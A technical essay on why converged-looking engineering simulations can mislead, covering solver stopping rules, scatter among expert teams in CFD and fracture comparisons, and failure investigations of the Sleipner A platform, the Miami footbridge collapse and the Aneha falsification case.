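A stopping rule that divides the residual by its starting value is looser when the first guess is poor. If a run begins with a residual of 1,000 units, a thousandfold drop leaves 1 unit. If the analyst restarts from an earlier solution with a residual of 10, the same rule requires a drop to 0.01, which is a hundred times stricter. *On Estimating Machine-Zero Residual* (2020) proposes dividing instead by a fixed reference, an estimate of the level at which round-off prevents further progress. The solver could then stop when the residual is, say, 100,000 times that level.

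A residual does not measure the error in the quantity of interest, whatever reference it is scaled by. For a single equation, *A Comparative Study of Iterative Riemann Solvers* (2022) gives the error as roughly the residual divided by the slope of the equation at the solution. In a structure, that slope is a stiffness. If the forces on a part are out of balance by 1 N, the displacement is wrong by 0.001 mm in a direction with a stiffness of 1,000 N/mm, but by 1 mm in a direction with a stiffness of 1 N/mm. Likewise, in a flow, a small imbalance spread over many cells can accompany a large error in the length of a separated region.

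*Estimate of the truncation error of a finite volume discretisation* (2015) notes that a high residual in one region can cause an error in another where the residual is low, so an average over the whole mesh can mislead. It recommends comparing the residual in every cell with the truncation error, which is the local mismatch between the exact equations and their approximation on the mesh. Once the residual is below about a tenth of the truncation error, further iterations gain little. ERCOFTAC's *Best Practice Advice AC4-01* reports evidence from flow around buildings that a stricter residual limit than normal is needed to avoid false results at the outlet.

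### Small changes that add up

Another common rule stops the run when the quantity of interest hardly changes from one iteration to the next. This can fail badly when convergence is slow. Suppose each change is a constant fraction r of the one before and the latest change is d. All the changes still to come add up to

d(r + r² + r³ + …) = d × r/(1 − r)

If r, the ratio of each change to the one before it, is 0.999 and the latest change is 0.01%, the remaining change is 0.01% × 999, or about 10%. With the same latest change, the remaining change is 1% if r is 0.99 and 0.09% if r is 0.9. In the first case, a peak stress or pressure loss that was still rising would be about 10% too low, even though the log shows changes of only 0.01% per iteration. Reducing the remaining change to 0.1% would take about 4,600 more iterations.

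Changes between single iterations are often noisy, so it helps to compare changes over longer blocks. If the drag rose by 4% over one block of 1,000 iterations and by 1.5% over the next, the ratio of the two changes is 0.375 and the estimated remaining rise is about 0.9%. This estimate assumes that the ratio stays constant, and it fails if the value oscillates.

Rounding in a solver's printed output can hide a slow drift. *Full-field prediction for engineering-scale three-dimensional aircraft with multigrid-hierarchical learning* (2026) counts a run as converged once the drag stays within ±0.02% of its final value. The program prints only five significant digits, so the paper does not use a narrower band. This definition requires a run that continued well past convergence, since a run that stopped early has no reliable final value.

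*Convergence of iterative methods based on Neumann series for composite materials* (2017) compares three stopping tests for stress calculations in composite materials, all at the same tolerance. The test based on the balance of forces required the most iterations, and the test based on the change between successive estimates was the least demanding. In other problems, a solver may be unable to meet a strict residual rule. *Sensitivities of Free-Air RANS and DDES Methods on the High-Lift NASA CRM* (2024), a study of an airliner with its flaps extended, instead measures how much the lift, drag and pitching moment fluctuate over the last 10,000 iterations. The duct flow that Hosder and colleagues simulated would pass such a test despite its high residuals.

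Agreement with theory does not replace any of these tests. *CFD Forge* (Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes an AI agent system in which fixed numerical checks decide whether to accept a run. One nozzle simulation, stopped after 1 millisecond of flow time, came within 0.7% of theory at the exit. But the mass flow still differed by 1.35% along the nozzle, well above the 0.1% limit, and other monitored values were drifting by 2%. A settled run of the same nozzle differed from theory by up to 1.8%, so the early agreement was a coincidence.

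### Flows that never become steady

Swirls usually break away from alternate sides of a cylinder or tall building, making the forces on it oscillate. Tominaga and colleagues state that a steady calculation cannot reproduce this motion, and that an unsteady one with a standard k-ε model often fails to as well. A steady solver may oscillate without converging, or it may settle on a smooth, symmetrical wake that does not occur in the real flow. For a cylinder at a Reynolds number of 100, published steady solutions give a drag coefficient of about 1.06, while the flow with alternating swirls gives about 1.34. The steady value is therefore about a fifth too low, even though the solver's residuals can fall to zero. Modelling only half of the body, with a symmetry plane, also suppresses the alternating swirls.

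An unsteady run adds a time step to the numerical choices. Let an oscillation have n steps per period. The simplest implicit method, backward Euler, multiplies its amplitude in each period by

(1 + (2π/n)²)^(−n/2)

Backward Euler time stepping artificially damps oscillations. After one cycle, an undriven oscillation keeps a fraction 0.39 of its amplitude with 20 time steps per cycle, and 0.82 with 100. A real wake keeps feeding energy into the oscillation, which can offset this loss, but a long time step can still weaken the oscillation or stop it. The computed peak force is then too low. Repeating the run with half the time step reveals the error.

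Many unsteady solvers also iterate within each time step. *Iterative projection method for unsteady Navier-Stokes equations with high Reynolds numbers* (2023) notes that how many iterations will be enough is not known before the run. When its solver iterated until it met a tolerance, rather than a fixed number of times, it needed an average of 5.2 iterations per step on a coarse mesh and only 1 on finer ones.

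The analyst then averages the forces over a window of time. If the drag swings by 10% around its mean and the window covers one and a half periods, the extra half period can raise or lower the average by up to 10%/(1.5π), or 2%. With ten and a half periods, the shift is at most 0.3%. Irregular turbulence needs longer windows because the random error in the average shrinks only with the square root of the averaging time. Averaging from the start of the run also includes the start-up in the result. A reviewer who has the full time history can try a different window and check whether the average changes.

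### A cube with settled drag and growing side forces

A simulation of turbulent flow past a cube on a wall shows how a steady average can mislead. Oza and colleagues ran it for 80 time units, where one unit is the time the flow takes to travel the cube's height. The solver finished normally, and inflow and outflow balanced almost exactly. Over the last 20 time units, the mean drag coefficient was 1.412 and drifted by only 0.075%.

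The force across the flow was still growing. It swung from side to side about every 10 time units, and its average size rose from 0.00183 in the first half of the window to 0.00385 in the second. That ratio of 2.10 was well above the limit of 1.25, so the run failed the check. The growth was not visible in the drag averaged over blocks of 10 time units, which changed by just 0.04% from one block to the next. Pictures of the sideways velocity at four different times also looked almost the same.

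Because of symmetry, the drag showed no sign of the growing side force. A swing to the left changes the drag by as much as an equal swing to the right, so a small swing affects the drag only in proportion to its square. The side force was still only about 0.5% of the drag, and the square of that is far too small to notice. If the side force kept doubling every period, it would reach a tenth of the drag after about four more periods. But its growth was already slowing, and its final size is unknown.

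The case is good evidence that drag can settle while the flow is still changing, but it is weaker evidence about the check. Oza and colleagues chose the limits after they had the data, and the window covered only about two swings. The wall treatment was also doubtful because the median y+ on the cube was 25, which is in the buffer layer.

### Force balance, load steps and contact in structures

A stress calculation needs similar stopping rules once the part yields, deflects a lot or touches another part. The analyst applies the load in steps, and within each step the solver iterates until the internal forces balance the load to within a tolerance, often around 0.5% of a reference force. If the reference force for a whole machine is 100 kN, the solver can leave 500 N out of balance. This is negligible for the frame but half the load on a clip that carries 1 kN.

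Errors grow near collapse because the structure becomes soft. Two hinged bars of length L form a shallow arch, with the middle hinge a small height h above the supports. A load P pushes the hinge down by a fraction w of that height. With elastic modulus E and bar area A,

P = EA(h/L)³ × w(1 − w)(2 − w)

The load reaches its maximum at a deflection of w = 0.42. Any further load makes the arch snap through and come to rest upside down at w = 2.15. At 95% of the maximum load, w is only 0.32 and the solver finds equilibrium at every step, but the stiffness has dropped to a fifth of its starting value. If an analyst stops there and reports only the stress, a reviewer can't tell that the arch is close to collapse, whereas a load-deflection curve would show it by flattening.

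A loose tolerance makes the computed limit less accurate. At the maximum load, a solver with a 2% force tolerance can accept w = 0.36, a deflection that is 16% too low. It can also accept loads up to 2% above the maximum, even though the upright arch has no equilibrium at those loads.

A large load step can skip the collapse. If the analyst applies the full load at once, the solver may find only the upside-down arch, which is a valid equilibrium. The force in the bars is proportional to w(2 − w), so it changes from 0.67 in compression just before the snap to 0.33 in tension after it, and the reported stress is halved. A plot of the deformed shape at its true scale shows that the arch has inverted.

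Buckling can also go unnoticed when the model has no imperfections. If a column is perfectly straight and its load is exactly central, nothing in the model pushes it sideways, and the solver can keep it straight far beyond the load at which a real column would buckle. Adding a small initial bend to the model, or running a separate buckling analysis, reveals the lower buckling load. Many programs also log a warning when the stiffness becomes negative in some direction.

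The first sign of collapse is often that the solver cannot find equilibrium. The analyst may mistake this for a numerical problem and add artificial damping, which absorbs the energy released by the collapse and lets the run finish. The output usually includes the energy lost to damping. If that energy is a sizeable share of the strain energy, damping is carrying load that the real structure would have to carry.

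Contact adds another tolerance because many programs let two touching surfaces overlap slightly and push them apart with a force proportional to the overlap. Suppose a shaft is 0.05 mm larger than its hole and 0.01 mm of overlap remains at the end of the run. Only 0.04 mm of the misfit then deforms the parts, so in an elastic model the contact pressure and the stresses around the hole are 20% too low. If a fixed force presses the parts together instead, the total contact force stays correct, but the overlap spreads it over a larger area and lowers the peak pressure.

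## Comparisons between expert teams

When several expert teams simulate the same part or flow, each chooses its own mesh, elements, wall treatment, domain and stopping rule. Their answers differ even though nobody is trying to mislead, so an analyst who wants a low drag or stress can report a value from the low end of the range without standing out. Organisers of such comparisons have measured this range for aircraft, medical devices and metal parts, and in a few cases have traced its causes.

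### Airliner drag since 2001

The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) has run its Drag Prediction Workshop since 2001. Teams from government, industry and universities calculate the forces on the same model airliner, and the organisers compare the results with each other and with wind-tunnel data. Engineers quote drag in counts, where one count is a drag coefficient of 0.0001. Such a model has very roughly 250 to 300 counts of drag in cruise.

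Tinoco, Brodersen and colleagues track the spread in drag predictions across the workshop series in *Summary of Data from the Sixth AIAA CFD Drag Prediction Workshop*. In 2001, 18 participants used 14 programs, and their drag values at one fixed lift ranged over 270 counts, about as much as the drag itself. In 2009, 29 sets of results from 19 organisations ranged over 152 counts, or 41 excluding one outlier.

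The organisers suspected that the meshes caused the scatter, so for 2009 they wrote meshing guidelines and supplied 18 families of meshes. The variation still disappointed them, and in 2012 they built a single family with six levels of refinement. Levy (2013) reports in *The CFD Drag Prediction Workshop Series* that the levels ran from 0.64 million to 138 million cells and that 22 teams submitted 57 sets of results. The organisers derived the other mesh types from the same points, so that teams whose programs needed tetrahedra could use the same spacing as teams with six-sided cells. Tinoco and colleagues report that the scatter had fallen further by 2016, when there were 25 teams and meshes of up to 208 million cells.

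Common meshes probably explain part of this improvement, but the workshops were not a controlled test. The aircraft changed, the programs had 15 years to improve, and in 2016 teams could still bring their own meshes. Unlike the 2001 figure, the 2009 figure uses drag values extrapolated to an infinitely fine mesh. A common mesh can also make teams agree on a wrong value, because they share its discretization error. Running the whole family of meshes reduces this risk.

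The agreement is also limited to flow that stays mostly attached. AIAA's *DPW-8 & AePW-4 Workshop Update* (2024) describes the results of the seventh workshop as consistent up to a lift coefficient of about 0.61. Beyond pitch-up, where the flow separates from part of the wing and the nose tends to rise, the results spread widely. The plot also shifts each curve to match the measurements near cruise, so the agreement shows that the curves have the same shape, but not that the teams calculated the same values.

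The organisers suspected that the scatter came from the turbulence models, the mesh near the shock, and the general limits of time-averaged simulation, but they had not yet separated these causes. AIAA's *DPW-8 & AePW-4 All-Hands Meeting and Mini Workshop 1* (2025) sets out a plan for separating them. A working group first measures the scatter on an airfoil, then looks for its causes on a simpler shape, and finally returns to the airfoil to try to reduce it. AIAA scheduled the eighth workshop, which includes this group, for June 2026.

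### A wing at low speed

A sister event, the High Lift Prediction Workshop, deals with take-off and landing, when the wing flies slowly at a steep angle. Its fifth edition came closer to separating the causes. The first test was a plain wing and body at 11 degrees, with little separation. High Lift Prediction Workshop's *Committee Summary* (2024), a preliminary analysis, gives two ranges for the time-averaged simulations:

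| Quantity | Same turbulence model, verified, converged, consistent meshes | All results |
|---|---|---|
| Lift coefficient | 1.076 to 1.080 | 1.065 to 1.085 |
| Drag coefficient | 0.0635 to 0.0640 | 0.063 to 0.067 |

The drag range is 5 counts (0.8%) in the first group and 40 counts in the second, wider group. The wider group includes other turbulence models as well as poor meshes and unfinished runs, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. The first group shows that competent teams can agree to within 1% when they solve the same equations carefully. There were no measurements for this case, so their agreement is not evidence that the turbulence model was right.

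The full range of drag results extends only 5 counts below the narrow range but 30 counts above it. On this wing, the extra variation mostly raised the computed drag, so a very low value is more unusual than the total spread suggests.

The committee expected that teams would probably not agree in this way if the wing had more separation. Its second set of tests supports this. The teams added a slat (a movable surface at the wing's front edge), then a flap at the rear edge, then an engine housing. The table gives the scatter in lift coefficient, which the committee defines as 2√3 times the standard deviation. This equals the full range of the results if they are evenly spread.

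| Wing | Time-averaged, low angle | Time-averaged, near maximum lift | Hybrid, near maximum lift | Large-eddy, near maximum lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slat | 0.048 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Slat and flap | 0.077 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Slat, flap and engine housing | 0.097 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

A wing of this kind reaches a lift coefficient of roughly 2.5 at most, so a scatter of 0.47 is nearly a fifth of the maximum. Large-eddy simulations compute the larger eddies directly, and hybrid simulations do so only away from the walls. These newer methods agreed better near maximum lift, but not everywhere. On the plain wing, the large-eddy results differed by about 0.1 in lift coefficient and seemed to converge towards two separate answers.

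The solver may cause some of the spread near maximum lift that looks like a failure of the turbulence models. Time-averaged simulations often show wedges of separated flow behind the brackets that hold the slat, and the High Lift Prediction Workshop committee now links these wedges more strongly to poor residual convergence than before. Programs that automatically refine the mesh where the flow requires it also produced less scatter at the previous workshop, although High Lift Prediction Workshop (2024) lists iterative error and multiple solutions as remaining problems in separated flow. A reviewer who sees a high maximum lift should therefore check the residuals before debating the choice of turbulence model.

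### A nozzle and a pump for blood

Manufacturers send flow simulations to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as evidence that devices carrying blood are safe. To find out how far it could rely on them, the FDA asked groups around the world to simulate a small nozzle in which a tube narrows to a throat and then suddenly widens. Twenty-eight groups did so without seeing the measurements. Many did well when the flow was laminar, at a Reynolds number of 500 in the throat. At the higher Reynolds numbers, only two groups matched the measured centreline speed in any case.

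*Assessment of CFD Performance in Simulations* adds that turbulence models could not accurately predict speeds or shear stresses in the recirculating flow beyond the expansion. It concludes that simulations in device submissions need careful experimental validation.

The laminar case needs no turbulence model, so all the groups could solve the same equations, and their results differed mainly because of the mesh, the solver and the inlet conditions. The much worse results at higher speeds therefore suggest a problem with the turbulence models. This evidence is indirect, because each group chose its mesh and model together, and small numerical errors also strongly affect a flow that is becoming turbulent.

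The flow also responds strongly to small differences in the laboratory. At a throat Reynolds number of 2,000, the uncertainty in the measured size and speed of the jet was about 60%. Hariharan (2011) estimates that the laboratories could cut this to about 15% by holding flow rate and viscosity to within 5% and matching the turbulence at the inlet. Part of the disagreement between simulation and experiment in this case therefore comes from uncertainty about the actual inflow.

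The FDA's second study, of a centrifugal blood pump, received 24 submissions. Malinauskas (2017) reports that 57% of the predictions of pressure head (the pressure rise across the pump) were within one standard deviation of the measured mean. If the measurements followed a bell curve, about 68% of new measurements would fall in that range, so the simulations did not do much worse than a repeat measurement would. Predictions of local speed were less reliable, mostly where the flow separated.

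### Stress and fracture

The Sandia Fracture Challenge, run by a US national laboratory, asks teams to predict how a metal part will tear without seeing the test results. Thirteen teams entered the first round, using methods from simple hand formulas to simulations of the metal's internal structure. *The Sandia Fracture Challenge* reports "a striking lack of consistency across research groups". After the second round, the organisers traced errors to inconsistent boundary conditions, difficulty fitting material models to limited data, and missing heat effects. Few teams had given uncertainty bounds.

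Entrants in the third round had to predict the failure of a 3D-printed steel bar with holes and internal cavities. *The Third Sandia Fracture Challenge* finds that teams generally predicted overall deformation and failure better than in earlier rounds, and suggests that the models had matured and that teams had adopted good practice from those rounds. Most of the known causes of the spread in predictions were differences in physical models and boundary conditions. The challenge is therefore a poor baseline for the spread in elastic peak stress calculations, where analysts agree on the equations and differ mainly in mesh and stress recovery.

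A European round robin comes closer to everyday stress analysis, because it asked volunteers to analyse some welded plate and shell structures using their normal industry practice. *The FENET Plate/Shell Fabrication Procedural Benchmarks and 'Round-Robin' Exercise* expresses concern about the amount of human error and the lack of checking on cases that some would call simple. NAFEMS notes that some participants used thick-shell elements and most did not, probably because disciplines disagree about when a plate becomes thick. The stress varied sharply across the weld throat, so an analyst who reports the average gets a different answer from one who reports the peak.

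In *Round robin on local stress evaluation for fatigue by various FEM software*, Nussbaumer and Grigoriou gave every participant the same node coordinates and elements for five two-dimensional models and three solid ones, so any difference had to come from the program or the stress recovery. In the comparison by Meneghetti and colleagues, two of the seven programs gave peak stresses about 25% lower than the others because of how they recovered the stress. A common mesh therefore narrows the spread in peak stress only if everyone also recovers the stress in the same way.

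### Volunteers with nothing to sell

These comparisons measure the scatter among analysts working in good faith, but the volunteers probably have more skill and more interest in accuracy than the average analyst. They know that others will examine their work, and anyone entering the High Lift Prediction Workshop agrees that the results will become public. Active participants also share their work in focus groups before the event, according to the workshop's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so their results are not independent.

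All of this would make the scatter smaller than in ordinary practice. But organisers pick difficult problems and welcome experimental methods, which makes it larger. A workshop's percentage therefore doesn't apply directly to a routine bracket or duct.

The participants also have no reason to understate drag or stress, because matching the experiment is what would make them look good. They could have tuned their results to match at the first drag workshop, where the wind-tunnel data were already public, but not in the blind studies. Neither arrangement shows what happens when a low value wins a contract. A reviewer can therefore use the workshops to judge how far an analyst could shift a result by choosing a favourable mesh or solver, but not how often analysts do so.

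### One result at the favourable edge

Suppose a submission gives the low-speed wing a drag coefficient of 0.0630, the lowest value in the full range. If the analyst states that the run used the same turbulence model as the narrow group, on an equivalent mesh and fully converged, the right comparison is the narrow group's range of 0.0635 to 0.0640. The result is below that range, so the reviewer has good reason to ask what was different. If the analyst used another turbulence model, the narrow range does not apply, and having the lowest value is not suspicious in itself, because some team must have it even when every team is honest.

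A result at the favourable end of the spread is weak evidence that the analyst selected it. In a made-up example, 100 of 1,000 analysts select favourable results, and half of their submissions land in the most favourable tenth of the honest spread. That tenth then contains 50 selected results and 90 from the 900 honest analysts, so a reviewer who accused everyone in it would be wrong almost two times out of three.

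If each analyst makes a second, unrelated submission, about 25 of the selective analysts and 9 of the honest ones land in that tenth both times. With a third submission, about 12 selective analysts and 1 honest one land there all three times. The calculation assumes that an honest analyst's errors are independent from one job to the next, but they often are not. Someone who reuses the same coarse element size at every fillet will unintentionally report low stresses every time. A run of favourable results is therefore good evidence that an analyst's work is biased, but much weaker evidence that the bias is deliberate.

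### A lean across many submissions

Mild selection is harder to detect. If results follow a bell curve, an analyst who always reports the better of two runs gains 0.56 standard deviations on average. A single result that favourable is unremarkable, since 29% of honest results are at least as good. But the random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of submissions. Over 13 submissions, an average gain of 0.56 standard deviations is two standard errors above zero, which honest analysts would reach only about 2% of the time. At that threshold, a reviewer needs about 23 submissions to have an 80% chance of detecting the habit.

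Few real parts have been studied in a workshop, so the reviewer has to create the baseline. One way is to recalculate a sample of submissions on finer meshes and record how far each reported value was above or below the new one. The sample should be random, because choosing suspicious cases would itself bias the results. Coarse meshes tend to lower peak stress for everybody, so it is fairer to compare one office's average difference with that of other offices that analyse similar parts than with zero.

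An office's reported stresses can be too low on average even if its analysts don't select favorable results, because engineers redesign parts that fail and submit parts that pass. If the true stress in a group of parts is exactly at the limit and unbiased calculations scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5%, half of the parts pass, and the reported stresses in that half are on average 4% too low. This effect fades for parts with a comfortable margin, so if the office's results are also low for those parts, a habit or a default setting is the more likely cause. If they are low only near the limit, the reviewer needs the results of the rejected designs and abandoned runs, because ordinary redesign and deliberate selection leave the same pattern in the submitted results.

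## Failure investigations

Failure investigations examine real structures that people built using a wrong number, whereas no real structure depends on the numbers that teams disagree about in expert comparisons. The best-known failure involving a poor mesh is the sinking of Sleipner A, the concrete base of a Norwegian gas platform, in a fjord near Stavanger on 23 August 1991.

### The tricell wall

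*Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) describes the base as a cluster of 24 hollow concrete cells, four of which continued upwards as shafts to carry the deck. The outer walls were round and the walls between the cells were straight. Where three cells met, the straight walls enclosed a small triangular space called a tricell. The base had 32 tricells, all open at the top, so they filled with seawater once the cells were under the surface. Their walls then had to keep the water out of the surrounding cells and shafts.

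The base was lost while the crew was lowering it to prepare for fitting the deck. This takes a platform of this type about 20 m deeper than it will sit in service, so the water pressure on its walls peaks before it has produced any gas. About 5 m short of the planned depth, a tricell wall broke and water poured into the drill shaft faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank in about 18 minutes. Lindberg reports in *Sleipner A GBS* that all 22 people on board escaped unhurt. Collins and colleagues put the total loss at about $700 million.

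The designers could not add a safety margin by thickening every wall, because an overly heavy base would not float. They used low safety factors and specified the curved outer walls at 490 mm instead of 500 mm, which shows how much they trusted their calculations.

### How the analysis lost almost half of the shear

The water pushes the middle of a tricell wall sideways, and the joints at its two ends hold it back. The quantity of interest was the shear force, which acts to slide the end of the wall past the joint. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) gives the findings of Statoil, which operated the field. The designers had divided the whole structure into 23,000 elements, and the calculated shear forces in the area that failed were only 53% of the correct values, so the correct forces were 89% larger than the calculated ones. Many accounts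 describe this as a 47% underestimate, although some give 45%.

The mesh was coarse because the computers of the time could not handle a finer one for the whole platform (NAFEMS, *The Sleipner Incident*, 2016). Analysts normally build a separate, finer model of a critical region in such cases. The elements near the joint were also skewed. *The Loss of the Sleipner A Platform* (Barry, 2013), a student paper and therefore a weaker source, reports that the program returned one stress for each element and that the analysts extracted the shear by fitting a parabola to these values and extending it to the end of the wall.

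NAFEMS shows that in a rectangular element on this wall, the shear stress at the centre equals the average across the wall's thickness at that point, so even a very coarse mesh of rectangles can give the right shear force. When NAFEMS repeated the analysis with skewed elements like those in the Sleipner model, the value at the centre was wrong by 48%. As an estimate of the highest shear, which occurs at the end of the wall, it was wrong by 62%.

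Barry blames the parabola, since the real shear changes along the wall in a straight line. That can't be the full explanation, because a parabola through three points on a straight line is the same straight line. The curve does harm by enlarging errors that are already there. Suppose three equal elements cover half the wall, from the joint to the middle, with stresses s₁, s₂ and s₃, where s₁ is nearest the joint. Extending a parabola to the joint gives

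end value = 1.875 s₁ − 1.25 s₂ + 0.375 s₃

The correct stresses at the three centres are 83%, 50% and 17% of the end value. If the first is 30% too low and the others are right, the formula gives 53% of the correct shear, the same proportion Statoil reported. A straight line through the first two values would have given 62%. The real mesh may have had a different layout, but the example shows that one moderately wrong element next to the joint can produce an error this large.

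### Half the water load at each end

A hand calculation of the same shear needs only the water depth and the span of the wall. The values that NAFEMS uses imply a span of 5 m and a thickness of 0.55 m. Both ends of the wall are alike, so each carries half of the load, however stiff or flexible the joints are. For a strip of wall 1 m high under 65 m of seawater, the estimated head (depth of water) at which the wall broke:

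- water pressure = 1,025 × 9.81 × 65 = 654,000 N/m², or 654 kPa
- load on the strip = 654 × 5 = 3,270 kN
- shear at each end = 3,270/2 = about 1,630 kN

The finite element model would have given about 870 kN at this depth. A reviewer with a drawing, a calculator and the printed shear forces could have found the discrepancy in a few minutes, without knowing anything about the elements.

NAFEMS also estimated the other two forces in the wall by hand and compared them with a refined model. The hand estimate of the bending moment was about 14% too high, because it assumes that the joint does not rotate, and the estimate of the compression along the wall was about 9% too low. Both forces depend on how the joint deforms, so only the shear estimate is exact, but NAFEMS considers all three good enough to design the wall.

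The engineers who designed the replacement platform used hand calculations. Collins and colleagues explain that correcting the software would have taken too long, when the delay was costing perhaps $1 million a day in lost gas production. By the time new computer results arrived, the builders had finished most of the structure. According to Barry, the new tricell joint was 70% stronger than the old one in tests. Increasing the depth at which the old wall broke by 70% gives a head of about 110 m for the new joint.

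The software examined several thousand locations under several hundred load cases and identified the critical ones, which the original team then checked manually. The ends of the tricell walls were not on the list of critical locations because their calculated shear was so low. A reviewer who checks only the locations that the analysis marks as critical can therefore miss the places where the analysis is wrong. Statoil also found that the results had received few independent evaluations, and that the internal controls should have caught the errors.

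### Missing steel and a generous design code

The calculated shear force was too low, so the wall was designed too weak. Stirrups, steel bars that run through a wall's thickness and tie its two faces together, are the usual protection against shear. The tricell walls had 12 mm stirrups lower down, but these stopped just below where the wall failed. A thicker bar, about 1 m long with a plate at each end, crossed the joint but was too short to reach far into the walls.

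The firm that had designed the structure hired Collins and his colleague Vecchio to study the failure. Their model of the wall as built accounts for how cracked concrete carries load, and its first run predicted failure at a head of 62 m, close to the actual 65 m. They already knew the actual figure, but the agreement is still good for a shear failure. The model placed the fracture around the ends of the short bar. If the stirrups had continued upwards, or the bar had been half a metre longer, the wall would have withstood about 20 m more head.

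A rough calculation supports the figure for the stirrups. Stirrups spaced 170 mm by 340 mm, as they were just below the failure, could carry about 490 kN per metre of wall across a 45-degree crack, assuming a yield stress of 500 MPa. Each extra metre of water adds 25 kN to the shear at the end, so 490 kN corresponds to about 20 m of water. However, the wall needed to hold 70 m with a safety factor of 1.5, and neither change alone would have given it the required strength of 105 m.

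The strength calculation was also wrong. The formulas in the Norwegian concrete code of 1977 overestimated how much compression along a wall helps it resist shear, so they predicted that the wall would fail only at 120 m. The last row of the table estimates the wall's apparent strength with both errors combined, assuming that strength and load scale in proportion.

| Basis | Water head at failure |
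|---|---|
| Actual failure | About 65 m |
| Toronto model, after the loss | 62 m |
| Required strength | 105 m |
| 1977 code formulas | 120 m |
| 1977 code formulas with the shear 47% too low | About 230 m |

The common account that a bad mesh sank the platform leaves out other errors that could have sunk it anyway. The code value of 120 m appears to assume the correct shear force. If so, the wall would have passed the code check even with a perfect mesh. Statoil reached a similar conclusion on different grounds, finding that correct forces would still not have produced a correct design because the joint needed its own detailed analysis. A correct shear force might still have helped. It would have cut the apparent margin at 70 m from more than 3 to about 1.7, and the software's output might then have prompted an engineer to look at the joint.

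### The dispute over causes

Investigators agree on which wall failed. Statoil considered 24 other possible causes before settling on that wall's failure. The builder, Norwegian Contractors, reached the same main conclusion in its own inquiry and confirmed it with full-scale tests of eight sections, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

The three accounts describe the causes differently. Statoil listed three errors: the analysis, the reinforcement detail, and the failure to design the joint separately. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (Ivar 1997), a paper from the research institute SINTEF, names two, the finite element analysis and the reinforcement detail. It recommends that commercial software warn users automatically when a model is at risk of such errors. Collins and colleagues give more weight to the design code than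 the other two do. That emphasis suited the design firm that had hired them, but it may still be right. Everyone had a lot of money at stake, and Lindberg reports that Norwegian Contractors and its partner Aker later paid insurers and other parties 340 million kroner without admitting liability.

Another explanation adds the size effect, the tendency of large concrete members to fail at a lower stress than small ones of the same shape. A big member stores more elastic energy, and a growing crack releases it. One version of the claim is that this cut the shear strength of the tricell wall by about 40%. Northwestern University's *After a 35-Year Push, Bažant’s Size Effect Law Adopted for ACI Design* gives the correction that the American Concrete Institute (ACI) adopted in 2019. The calculated strength of a member of depth d is multiplied by

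λ = √(2/(1 + d/254 mm)), but never by more than 1

For a depth of 0.55 m, λ is about 0.8, a reduction of 20%, not 40%. The difference may arise because the ACI factor starts at 1 for a member 254 mm deep. Measured from a very small specimen, the same law gives a reduction of 44%.

How much the size effect can explain depends on the baseline. A 20% cut would lower the code's 120 m to about 95 m, less than half of the way to the actual 65 m. A 40% cut would lower it to 72 m and leave little for the compression error that Collins and colleagues blame to explain. The 20% figure is fairer if the code formulas were fitted to tests on beams of ordinary laboratory size. Yu, Le and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of Main Models for Size Effect on Shear Strength*, found that 87% of the beams in a large collection of shear tests were less than 508 mm deep.

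Yu and colleagues also criticise a later extension of the Toronto theory for deep beams, but they accept the theory itself up to about 508 mm. The tricell wall is close to that limit, so their objection barely weakens the 62 m prediction. The Toronto researchers also acknowledge the size effect. In *Shear Behaviour of Thick Slabs*, Collins, Quach and Bentz (2020) tested a strip 4 m thick and found that the 2014 ACI code can dangerously overestimate the shear strength of very thick slabs without shear reinforcement. The full-scale Sleipner tests cannot isolate the size effect, because a full-scale specimen includes it along with every other cause of weakness.

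### The Florida bridge and a choice among models

On 15 March 2018, an unfinished concrete footbridge for Florida International University fell onto a busy road in Miami, killing one worker and five people in vehicles. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida, March 15, 2018* (2019), places the failure at one end of the 53 m span, where a diagonal and a vertical member met the deck.

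A diagonal pushes both down on the deck and along it. The push along the deck, which engineers call interface shear, tends to slide the foot of the diagonal over the surface where it joins the deck. If the diagonal carries the whole support force R at that end and makes an angle θ with the deck, the interface shear is R/tan θ, or about 1.7R at 30 degrees. While such a span rests only on its two ends, R is roughly half its weight, so a reviewer can estimate the interface shear by hand, much as at Sleipner. The estimate becomes harder once the span is joined to other parts of the bridge.

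The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had several computer models of the bridge that gave different forces at the same connections, and it used the models with the lower forces. FIGG reportedly understated the interface shear by 41 to 91%, depending on the connection, which probably means that the correct force was larger than the design force by that percentage. The worst case would then be close to Sleipner, where the correct force was 89% larger. If the percentages are instead relative to the correct force, FIGG designed one connection for less than a tenth of its load. NTSB compares FIGG's shear forces with those from a separate analysis by the Federal Highway Administration. As at Sleipner, the designer also overestimated the strength of the connection.

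Mesh density did not cause this collapse, and a finer mesh would not have corrected the forces. A reviewer who received only one of the models would have had little reason to doubt it, but a table of the forces from all of them would have shown the disagreement at once. The case therefore resembles Hosder's duct, where an analyst could choose among several defensible runs. The outcome alone does not establish that FIGG chose the lower forces because they were lower, and the NTSB's own rules keep it from assigning fault or blame.

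An outside firm, Louis Berger, had done an independent peer review of the design and missed the error. By the usual account, it modelled only the finished bridge and did not check the construction stages or analyse the connections in detail. Its engineer told investigators that he had proposed to examine the connections, but that the agreed fee and time did not cover the work. The NTSB calls the review incomplete and the firm unqualified to do it. Anyone who relies on a review certificate should ask which members, connections and stages the reviewer recalculated.

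Two days before the collapse, someone photographed cracks 3 to 4 inches (about 75 to 100 mm) deep at the end that later failed. The calculations had shown no problem, but cracks that deep near a connection that should have had a comfortable margin were a reason to doubt the forces in the design. On the day of the collapse, workers were tightening steel rods inside the diagonal.

### Altered inputs in Japan

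Unlike the previous two cases, a Japanese case offers good evidence that someone meant to mislead. In November 2005, Japan's construction ministry disclosed that Hidetsugu Aneha, an architect who prepared structural calculations for other firms, had falsified them for a number of apartment blocks and hotels. The count eventually approached 100. Aneha had reduced the earthquake forces in the calculations so that frames with too little steel appeared strong enough. Local authorities and private inspection companies had approved the documents.

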